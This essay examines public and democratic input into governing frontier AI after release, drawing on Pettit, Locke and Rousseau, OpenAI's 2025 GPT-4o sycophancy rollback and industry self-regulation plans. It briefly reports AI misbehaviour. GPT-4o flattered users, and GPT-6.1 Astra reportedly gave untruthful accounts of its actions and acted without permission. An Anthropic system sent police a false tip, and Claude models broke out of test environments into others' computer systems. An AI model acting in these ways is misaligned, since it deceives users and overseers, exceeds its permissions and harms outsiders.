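# Public and democratic input into the governance of frontier AI systems after deployment

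## Decisions made about an AI system after its release

A frontier AI system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, together with the products and agents that run on it. Its operator is the company that runs it and can change it. Deployment is when the operator opens the system to people outside the company, usually through a chat application or an interface (API) that lets other firms build the model into their own software. Post-deployment governance consists of the decisions and rules used to monitor, change, restrict or withdraw a system that people already use.

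Some earlier work, such as *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), limits the term "frontier" to highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. A definition based on capability alone is broader because it also includes systems whose faults affect every user but don't threaten catastrophe.

### Why release does not end the decisions

A frontier system normally stays on the operator's computers after release. Users send their questions there, and the operator can change the system overnight. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because later restrictions on them are largely unenforceable.

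*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes an operator can make to an AI system into layers. At the model layer, the operator retrains or compresses the model. At the system layer, the operator changes only what surrounds the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the filters that block certain content, the tools the model may use, or the rules that route a question to one model or another. At the surface layer, the chatbot and the API may behave differently, or one model may replace another in the middle of a session. A change at any layer can alter what users experience while the product's name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall call an undisclosed change a silent update.

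Operators also have reasons to intervene. O'Brien and colleagues describe two kinds of risk that appear after release. Some were present from the start, but testing missed them because the range of possible uses is too broad to try out in advance, certain failures arise only when a model interacts with other systems or hostile users, or the harm takes time to build up. Others are new, because users and researchers find ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to tools, and the operator's own updates can introduce faults that the original tests did not cover.

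### The main decisions

Updating a model is the most routine of these decisions. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in the year after its launch in May 2024, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A rollback replaces a released version with an earlier one, as OpenAI did with a faulty update in April 2025. An operator can also rewrite its behaviour document, the published statement of how its model should act. OpenAI issued its latest rewrite on 29 October 2026. Tightening safeguards may not require a new model. OpenAI's rules for users under 18, for example, add protections to those that apply to everyone.

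Limiting access means restricting who may use a system, how much, or for what. In a hypothetical example from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of requests a customer may send per hour, and journalists then discover that a political group has used the extra capacity to run a destabilisation campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services.

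The most extreme decision is to retire a model, which for O'Brien and colleagues can include destroying it. Retirement can also happen almost unnoticed. Abraham and Bucknall record that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service since May 2024 while moving it through several versions. Customers who kept using the name therefore no longer reached the model they had started with.

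Finally, an operator decides whether to disclose an incident and in how much detail. OpenAI published two accounts of its April 2025 failure within a week. Doing nothing about a reported fault also counts as a decision, since the fault continues to affect users.

### What a behaviour document is

OpenAI's document on model behaviour is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the fullest description of how such a document works. The core of the Model Spec is a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users to determine which the model should follow when they conflict. A small set of hard rules binds everyone. Most of the rest consists of defaults, such as tone, which users and developers can override.

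OpenAI's Model Spec describes target behaviour, usually up to three months ahead of what current models do, so a gap between the text and a model's behaviour is normal. It covers the model but leaves out much of the surrounding product, including memory features, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. OpenAI intends it mainly for human readers and argues that publishing it lets outsiders distinguish bugs from intended behaviour, which gives people a text to cite when they complain.

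Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. Some input also comes from outside the company. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes some changes made in response to the reactions of about 1,000 people in pilot studies, but acknowledges that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

The October 2026 version arranges the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also drops much of the detailed advice on style, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported. How much the guidance changed is debatable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the texts line by line and, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judged the new one philosophically and practically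 similar to the old.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI made several of these decisions within a few days over a model update. OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update OpenAI added a signal drawn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice.

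OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of its behavior. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) adds that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and validated conspiracy theories. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the problem quickly, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. On 29 April it announced that it had removed the update.

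OpenAI had tested the update before launch. The automated evaluations looked fine, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they had not been looking for sycophancy in particular. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had instructed the model to avoid it in the Model Spec. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the update, which it later described as "the wrong call".

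OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the metrics looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and might release some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback. It admitted that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle, and said that it would in future explain even small updates and their known limitations.

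A later decision fits the first of these promises. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT‑6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. It is less clear whether the 2025 episode led to this stricter standard, and OpenAI set its own standard in both years.

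It is also uncertain how much the complaints contributed to the rollback. Dai and colleagues regard them as essential. In its account, OpenAI mentions user feedback, early usage data and internal signals, but does not say which mattered most. Users had helped to produce the flattery through their ratings before they exposed it in public posts.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

In its first account of the failure, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. The word needs care, because the AI industry uses it for quite different things. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate four:

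- **Wider use.** More people can use the technology, because it is cheaper or easier to operate. Stability AI promoted its image generator in these terms.
- **Wider development.** More people can help to build it. Over 1,000 volunteers around the world developed the language model BLOOM, which works in 46 languages.
- **Shared profits.** The wealth from AI reaches more people. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have companies commit in advance to donating part of any profits that exceeded a substantial fraction of world economic output, such as 1 per cent.
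- **Shared control over decisions.** More of the people affected have influence over how AI is used, developed and distributed.

Wider access and shared control can conflict. A drug-discovery tool is useful to a fairly small group of researchers, but others could use it to find new toxins, so a well-informed public might choose to restrict access to it. Seger and colleagues conclude that shared control takes precedence, because wider access is good only if it accords with the interests and values of the people it affects. Someone who thinks people have a right to use such tools whatever the majority prefers will reject that ranking. Even so, access and control are distinct, because a company can give everyone access to a system while making every decision about it itself.

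Lin (2024), in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, warns of "democracy washing", where the label "democratizing AI" is used so generally that it discourages people from examining the practice behind it. OpenAI's 2026 essay on the Model Spec mixes two of the meanings when it recommends "democratized access" and then describes AI that more people can "help shape". This section is about shaping AI, which means having control over decisions about it and not just access to use it.

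### From being heard to settling the matter

People can have three levels of influence over a decision. At the weakest, their views reach the decision-makers, who have no duty to respond or act on them. At the next level, the operator must tell people what it will do and why. At the strongest, people can make the decision themselves. Public input means any view, report or vote from outside the operator that reaches the decision-makers, whether or not it binds them. Democratic control is narrower and exists only where the public or its representatives can make the final decision.

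Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US government's Model Cities programme for poor urban districts, drew this contrast in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks participation on eight rungs. The lowest two, manipulation and therapy, only imitate participation. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens begin to gain power on the sixth rung, partnership, where they can negotiate, and they gain more on the top two, delegated power and citizen control.

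Arnstein complained that when officials consult the public, they choose the questions and don't have to act on the answers. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but the mothers had not been told what else was possible. Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked free health insurance higher if they had known it was an option. Yet consultation sometimes worked. In Denver, planners believed that residents needed lessons in how to shop, because local storekeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same storekeepers gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

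*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a comparable scale for AI and illustrates it with rules on how far a system may try to persuade people.

| Level | Who decides the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes them alone. |
| 1 | A public process makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it wishes. |
| 2 | A public process writes the rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance. |
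| 3 | A public process writes the rules, and the company cannot veto them. |
| 4 | As at level 3, and the process starts automatically when a stated condition arises. |
| 5 | The public system also decides when and how such processes take place. |

A right to an answer falls somewhere between levels 1 and 2. A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues caution that if the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, a binding process commits everyone to a poor decision.

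The GPT‑4o episode ranks low on both scales. OpenAI heard from users through their ratings and posts, and it chose to respond. But it alone had the power to decide on the launch, the rollback and the reforms.

Whether the public can legitimately influence such decisions depends on two questions. Legitimacy here means the rightfulness of exercising power over others, as distinct from perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that it is rightful. The first question is whether public input makes an operator's governance of a released system rightful, or only more widely accepted. The second is whether the people who give the input are entitled to influence what others receive. For example, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Some of them complained about the update, and the rollback removed it for all of them, including the test users who had liked it.

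## The power held by those who run widely used AI systems

Someone can welcome OpenAI's rollback of April 2025 and still object to the position OpenAI was in. The company could change what hundreds of millions of people received, for better or worse, and none of them had a formal say. This objection is the core of the argument from concentrated power, which has four premises:

1. Operators can change what very many people receive from AI systems.
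2. Those people cannot make the operators answer for the changes.
3. Power of this kind is objectionable even when its holders use it well.
4. Public input would reduce it.

Together, the premises give a reason for public input into post-deployment governance, though its cost or the quality of the resulting decisions, for example, could outweigh that reason. The claim about operators' reach is the least controversial. OpenAI rolled out the faulty GPT‑4o update to ChatGPT's users in only two days. The claim that such power is objectionable even when the operator uses it well is the most unusual, because evidence of an operator's good behavior will not satisfy anyone who accepts it.

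### Domination as Pettit defines it

That claim comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party. Its best-known modern defender is the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, whose *Republicanism* (1997) argues that one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the person interfering can do it at will, without having to consider the interests or opinions of the person affected.

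Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave can do as he likes only while the master's good mood lasts, so he has every reason to flatter the master and watch for signs of a change. Pettit thinks this slave is plainly unfree, and that freedom therefore requires more than the absence of interference. He concludes that a person is unfree when subject to another's unchecked will, whether or not the other ever exercises it.

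Interference does not dominate a person who controls it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit imagines giving a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard, with instructions to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If Pettit asks for the key that evening and the friend refuses, the friend interferes with his choice, but on terms that Pettit set and can change. By the same reasoning, an operator could restrict a model severely without dominating the people affected, provided they controlled the rules. An operator that decided requests at its own discretion would dominate them even if it granted every one.

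Domination is different from market share and wealth. A water company may supply every house in a city without dominating anyone, because a regulator sets its prices and it can't cut off a household without cause. An AI company with a few thousand customers may dominate them if they have built their work around its model and it can withdraw the model at any time. Similarly, a modestly paid official who decides on visas may have much more power over a stranger's choices than a billionaire has. Market share and wealth still matter, because they bring more people within a company's reach and help it resist attempts at control.

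It is less obvious that changing an AI system interferes with anyone's choices. A bakery that stops making a customer's favourite loaf doesn't dominate him, and many changes to a chatbot are similar. The case for calling a change interference is stronger when people depend on a system for their work, because withdrawing it removes options they had planned around. It is stronger still when a change distorts the information people use to make choices, since Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference. In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally released a model that flattered its users. An operator could use the same controls to slant a model's advice deliberately, and the people relying on that advice would find it hard to notice.

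The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject Pettit's account of the kindly master. They argue that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little of it. If they are right, the objection to an operator's power depends on its record and incentives, and a company with a good record could answer it. Pettit replies that a slave who charms his master into leaving him alone has won his favour but is still not free. The dispute is hard to settle, but it may matter less for AI than for philosophy, because nobody can put a reliable probability on how a company will use a new technology under future owners or chief executives. Even Carter and Kramer's view therefore gives some reason to want a check on the operator's power.

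### Who can hold Anthropic's leaders to account

Whether affected people can hold operators accountable is an empirical question. Anthropic is a demanding test because its founders gave power over the company to a body outside its management.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) examined the company's filing with the US securities regulator, which sets out how votes are divided. Ordinary investors can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each but together never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote. The other 50.1 per cent belongs to a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits and is held by a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. They are Dario Amodei, who is chief executive, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Daniela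 Amodei, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that their votes would generally not affect the outcome of shareholder decisions. They would gain real influence only if most of the founders failed to agree on how to vote the Class F share, because its votes would then be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

The founders' majority does not give them control of the whole board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that, after the flotation, the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Lichtenberg names the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman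 of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. They choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board.

The trust is a real but indirect check on Anthropic's executives. A handful of trustees, whom the founders cannot outvote, can replace most of the board. But Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can influence a decision to update or restrict Claude only through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

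People who use Claude or are affected by it have no comparable power over the trustees, whom they cannot elect or remove. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' returns against its stated social purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce this duty. In Pettit's terms, a conscientious trustee is like a second kindly master who restrains the first but could stop doing so.

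Trustees who owe nothing to investors or public opinion may well protect affected people better than either would, as a defender of the trust could argue. If so, that would be a good reason to prefer Anthropic's structure to one in which the founders chose every director. But even if the trustees used their power well, that would not show that the people affected can check that power.

### The White House accord and the planned Standards Authority

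Arrangements that cover several companies have gone a little further towards outside scrutiny. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

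- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them.

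An external auditor is better than a company's own word, but the auditor reports to a committee of the board, and none of the four layers includes users or other affected people. The accord also creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described its terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The elected president represented the American public, but the accord gave him no legal means of holding the companies to it.

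Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a permanent body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.

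Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modeled their planned standards authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the new authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce its standards. They originally wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order to create one did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

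Nobody yet sits on the Standards Authority. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the plan by 李, lists some of the people the working group has discussed for senior posts. They include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump. Beth Barnes, founder of the AI evaluation group METR, is a possible scientific adviser. The working group had not approached everyone on its list or decided who could become a member. Several of these people have held public office, but the companies would choose them, and the reported plans include no seat for users or the wider public.

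Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, which competes with the leading American companies, accused them of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted the need for rules, but said that companies disagreed about who should draft them, who could take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez has a commercial interest in how these questions are answered, but they apply equally to people outside the industry.

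In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) identifies a weakness in the comparison between the Standards Authority and FINRA. Austin argues that self-regulation of brokers works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA, whereas nobody would supervise the Standards Authority. Under current plans, its member companies would follow rules they wrote themselves. That could make their systems safer, but it would not make the companies answerable to the people those systems affect.

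### Switching to a competitor

None of this would matter much if people could protect themselves by leaving. The political theorist Robert S. Taylor, working in Pettit's tradition, argues in *Exit Left* (2017) that competitive markets reduce domination. A firm has little power over customers who can easily leave, and the fear of losing them forces it to consider their interests. This argument is sound for much everyday use of chatbots. Someone who dislikes a change in ChatGPT's manner can switch to Claude or Google's Gemini the same afternoon, without attending a meeting or persuading a majority.

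Leaving a system becomes harder as people come to rely on it. A chatbot may hold months of a user's history, and a business that has built a model into its software has to rewrite and retest that software before changing supplier. Customers also can't decide to leave over a change they don't know about, such as the undisclosed updates that Abraham and Bucknall describe.

Competition has a further weakness, which the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). If rival firms share a fault, each loses dissatisfied customers to the others and gains theirs in return, so no firm loses enough business to make it change. Flattery could become a fault of this kind. OpenAI's test users liked the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o, and a market that rewards what people enjoy in the short run may push every operator toward flattery. Common standards have a similar effect. The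 accord and the Standards Authority may improve safety, but a user who objects to a rule that all the leading companies share can't avoid it by switching between them.

The reply that users can switch fails for people who never chose the system. VandeHei and Allen (2026) mention in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that one of Anthropic's AI systems sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Mascellino notes four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The owners of those systems could not have avoided the intrusion by cancelling a subscription. Those four cases arose in testing, but a deployed agent that sends messages and acts on websites can affect outsiders in the same way. Switching therefore answers the argument only for some users and some decisions, and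 people with the least connection to an operator still have the least influence over it.

### Governments as a check and as a danger

Elected governments offer those people some protection. If a government can make an operator change its system, and voters can dismiss the government, the public has indirect control over the operator without any new procedure. Some of that control already exists. After Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who manage the government's dealings with AI companies, declared that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and that the process was "not optional". Regulators and courts have other powers over operators, but they mostly use them after something has gone wrong.

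It is less clear how far voters control this oversight. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models in August 2026, but that the government kept its rules private. Voters can't easily judge officials by rules they are not allowed to read. Austin also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, while the administration has preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. This suggests that a general election is an imprecise way of controlling decisions about AI, though one poll does not prove that policy is illegitimate, since governments may reasonably depart from public opinion on a particular issue.

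Governments can also dominate. Pettit calls the domination of one private party by another *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*. A remedy for private domination can produce state domination. Austin reports that Trump threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down development, weeks before he praised them for policing themselves. Around the time of the threat, the Federal Trade Commission quietly began to investigate the industry. Days after the companies signed the accord, Trump appointed the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to the Super Intelligence Force, so the same official was investigating the companies and helping to manage the government's relations with them. Austin thinks these events leave the administration free to approve or punish cooperation as it likes.

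A government official with unchecked power over an AI operator could press it to change what its model tells people about the government. Moving control from a company to such an official would replace one unchecked power with another, and the official would also have the backing of police and prosecutors. This is a good reason not to treat state control as the automatic remedy. The present arrangements are still a problem, because the concern is about unchecked power in general. That concern supports dividing authority between bodies that can stop each other and giving the people affected ways to challenge all of them.

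### What Amodei and Altman have said

The heads of the two best-known AI companies accept that they should not decide everything alone. Bolt (2026) reports in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* that Amodei has conceded that "no one" elected him. When a CBS interviewer asked in September 2026 whether he would be willing to give up the technology to the government, he said he would, "to the right combination of governments". He then backed away from a handover and spoke of oversight or "joint governance" by several democracies, which he said would take years to arrange. He worried that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

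*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes that exchange and several of Amodei's other statements. In an essay from the same month, Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". In a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that representative government might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but said he would not do this now "because the legislative process is so slow".

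Lovely is unconvinced. He argues that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such powerful AI at all, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else. He also notes that Amodei expects shared government oversight to take years, yet has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. This timing objection is more relevant to systems already in use. If Amodei's forecast is right, companies will make the most important decisions alone, before shared oversight is in place.

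Amodei's point about slow legislatures deserves some weight, because no parliament could have debated and reversed the GPT‑4o update within days. But a legislature does not have to approve each update. It can set limits on what an operator may do and penalties for exceeding them, as it does for drug companies and airlines, and leave urgent decisions to people who must justify them afterwards.

In an October 2026 interview with *Politico*, which Austin quotes, Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for "people having the agency". He was contrasting OpenAI's approach to safeguards with Anthropic's stricter one. By agency he seems to mean that individuals decide for themselves how to use a capable system. Giving users that freedom is a respectable reason for an operator to restrict less. But someone still has to decide how many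 bad things are acceptable, and some of them will happen to people other than the user. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that trade.

Altman also uses the phrase "democratic AI" in a different sense. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, traces it to his argument that the United States and its allies must build the technology before authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power. Which countries lead in AI may matter enormously, but a company based in a democracy can still run its systems without any democratic control. Altman did call for national and international standards in his September 2026 address to the United Nations Security Council, and standards set by governments would constrain OpenAI in a way that its location does not.

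### Why a share of the profits is not a share of control

VandeHei and Allen compare three proposals from October 2026 for sharing company wealth with the public. Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a new public benefit fund, a stake that would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. Musk promised every American child a share in SpaceX. Altman has suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of OpenAI through a fund like Alaska's, which could pay the returns to citizens.

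Anthropic's share structure shows why none of this transfers control. The shares in its public benefit fund are Class N, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote except where the law requires one. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 per cent, but their shares are also Class N, so neither company has a general vote. The founders' Class F share earns nothing but carries a majority of the votes. Zinner observes that suppliers such as Google have some influence through their contracts to finance Anthropic. A citizen who benefits from a charitable fund has no such contract.

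The other two proposals would achieve little more. A child with one share would have at most a negligible vote. A government with 5 per cent of OpenAI would be a small minority shareholder, and it would profit whenever the company grew, which might make it more reluctant to regulate the company. Alaska's fund pays residents a dividend from oil wealth, but their influence over drilling comes from electing the state's government.

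Money can give people some protection against domination. A person with savings can more easily refuse a bad employer or pay for another service, and a large enough payment could make people less dependent on any one operator. But someone receiving an OpenAI dividend would still have received the sycophantic update, and would have had no more power than other users to remove it.

### Which kinds of public input would reduce this power

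Only some kinds of public input reduce operators' power. A survey or consultation that an operator can ignore may improve its decisions while leaving it free to do as it likes. Publicity can make ignoring people embarrassing, and OpenAI did withdraw its update after users complained in public. But embarrassment is an unreliable check because it works only when a fault attracts attention and the company cares about being embarrassed.

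Pettit puts great weight on contestation, the ability of people to challenge a decision before a body that can overturn it. An operator would have less arbitrary power if it had to give reasons for its decisions and a body independent of the company could reverse those that disregarded the people affected. That body would need to be open to complaints from non-users and answerable to the public, but it would not need to consult the public on every update. A regulator under an elected legislature might meet these conditions, so the argument doesn't single out citizens' assemblies or votes by users as the remedy.

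Majority votes could create a new kind of domination. If ChatGPT's users set its rules by majority vote, a minority who relied on it for an unusual purpose, such as frank medical information, would depend on the majority's goodwill instead of OpenAI's. Pettit emphasizes contestation, the ability of individuals to challenge what a majority has decided, partly in response to this danger.

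## Whether continuing consent gives the public a claim to a say

One argument for public input is that concentrated power gives an operator unchecked discretion. Another is that nobody may rule people who have no means of refusing, so an operator that keeps changing a system after release needs the continuing consent of the people who live with the changes. Assessing this second argument means asking what legitimacy is, whether people ever consent to those who rule them, and how much of a say their consent would require.

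### What legitimacy is

Legitimacy, or rightful power, is different from perceived legitimacy, the public's belief that power is rightful. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the word "legitimacy" for that belief, which matters in practice because people resist rules they regard as arbitrary. But an operator could win acceptance through advertising or by hiding what it does, and neither would give it a right to rule. A scrupulous court can also lose the public's confidence and still have rightful authority.

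Good results don't confer legitimacy. If someone invests a neighbour's savings without asking and doubles them, the neighbour is richer, but the investor still had no right to use the money. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues similarly that showing a state does more good than harm may justify having it, but does not show that it has a right to rule any particular person. For much the same reason, Abiri separates legitimacy from alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the right objectives safely. He points out that social media gave far more people the means to publish and organise, yet the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the terms.

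Acting within the law is also not enough to make an operator's power rightful. Property and contract law generally allow a company to alter or withdraw its own product, and users accept terms that permit this. But the pass laws of apartheid South Africa were valid statutes too. A law can help make power rightful, particularly when the people living under it had a fair part in making it, but then it is the fair process that matters, not the mere existence of the statute.

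OpenAI's rollback of GPT‑4o in April 2025 was widely welcomed and probably beneficial, and no one seems to have argued that it was unlawful. But it remains an open question whether OpenAI was entitled to make that decision alone.

### The argument from continuing consent

Most research on "democratic" AI concerns the development of models, as Dai and colleagues observe. It asks how the public might shape a model's training objectives or its behaviour document, much as voters choose a government. They find the comparison incomplete. Consent of the governed has to last for as long as the government stays in power, so citizens must also be able to object to what it is doing now and to revoke their consent. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

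1. Rule over people is legitimate only while they can withdraw their consent with effect.
2. Operators of widely used AI systems exercise a power over people that resembles rule.
3. Operators exercise much of this power after release.
4. Operators' power is therefore legitimate only if people have an effective way to object after release.

Step 3 holds because updates, restrictions and withdrawals all come after release. Step 2 is more true of some people and decisions than others, depending on how easily people can avoid the system. In support of step 2, Abiri notes that AI companies write the "constitutions" and safety rules that affect what people can say and learn through their models, although no political community has authorised them to do so. He also draws on the legal scholar Rory Van Loo's point that a company's authority doesn't come from the consent of the governed, even if the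 company adopts fair procedures.

Dai and colleagues draw a conclusion that is milder than their premise. They argue that operators cannot fully understand a system without hearing from the people who deal with it, and that those people deserve to have their concerns taken seriously. They propose a mechanism for collecting reports and acting on the patterns. But a user whose complaint reaches the operator has not withdrawn consent, just as a voter who writes to a minister has given the minister information but has not helped to remove them. If step 1 is true, collecting reports is not enough unless the operator also loses some of its freedom to carry on when enough people object. If being heard is enough, step 1 is a stronger premise than the argument needs.

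### Locke, Rousseau and the missing consent

The classic source for step 1 is John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Locke argued that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. People who consent then give their rulers power on trust, for limited purposes, and may remove rulers who betray that trust. Continuing consent applies to this trust more than to the original agreement, because Locke thought that anyone who had expressly agreed to join a political community belonged to it for good, and that the people could revoke only the authority they had given to particular rulers. This suits the AI case fairly well, since a user who objects to an update usually wants to keep the technology and be able to overrule the company running it.

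In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted citizens to assemble at regular intervals and vote on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave it in the hands of those now in office. Between assemblies, the people's silence could count as consent to their rulers' orders, but only if the people were free to oppose those orders. By Rousseau's standard, an AI operator could treat users' silence about an update as consent only if the users knew about the update and could have done something to stop it.

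Dai and colleagues also borrow Rousseau's idea of a "general will", suggesting that combined reports could help to form one out of many individual wills. They use the idea loosely, because Rousseau distinguished the general will, which aims at the common good, from the sum of what individuals privately want. Even well-sorted complaints are closer to that sum until people have considered what would be good for everyone.

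The standard objection to consent theory is that hardly anyone has consented to a state. Most people belong to one from birth without being asked. Locke answered that people consent tacitly, by owning land in a country or merely travelling on its roads. David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving. He compared calling this consent to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. Simmons agrees that few people have consented, and concludes that existing states lack legitimacy even where they are justified. If he is right, almost every government fails the standard in step 1, and the operators' lack of consent does not set them apart.

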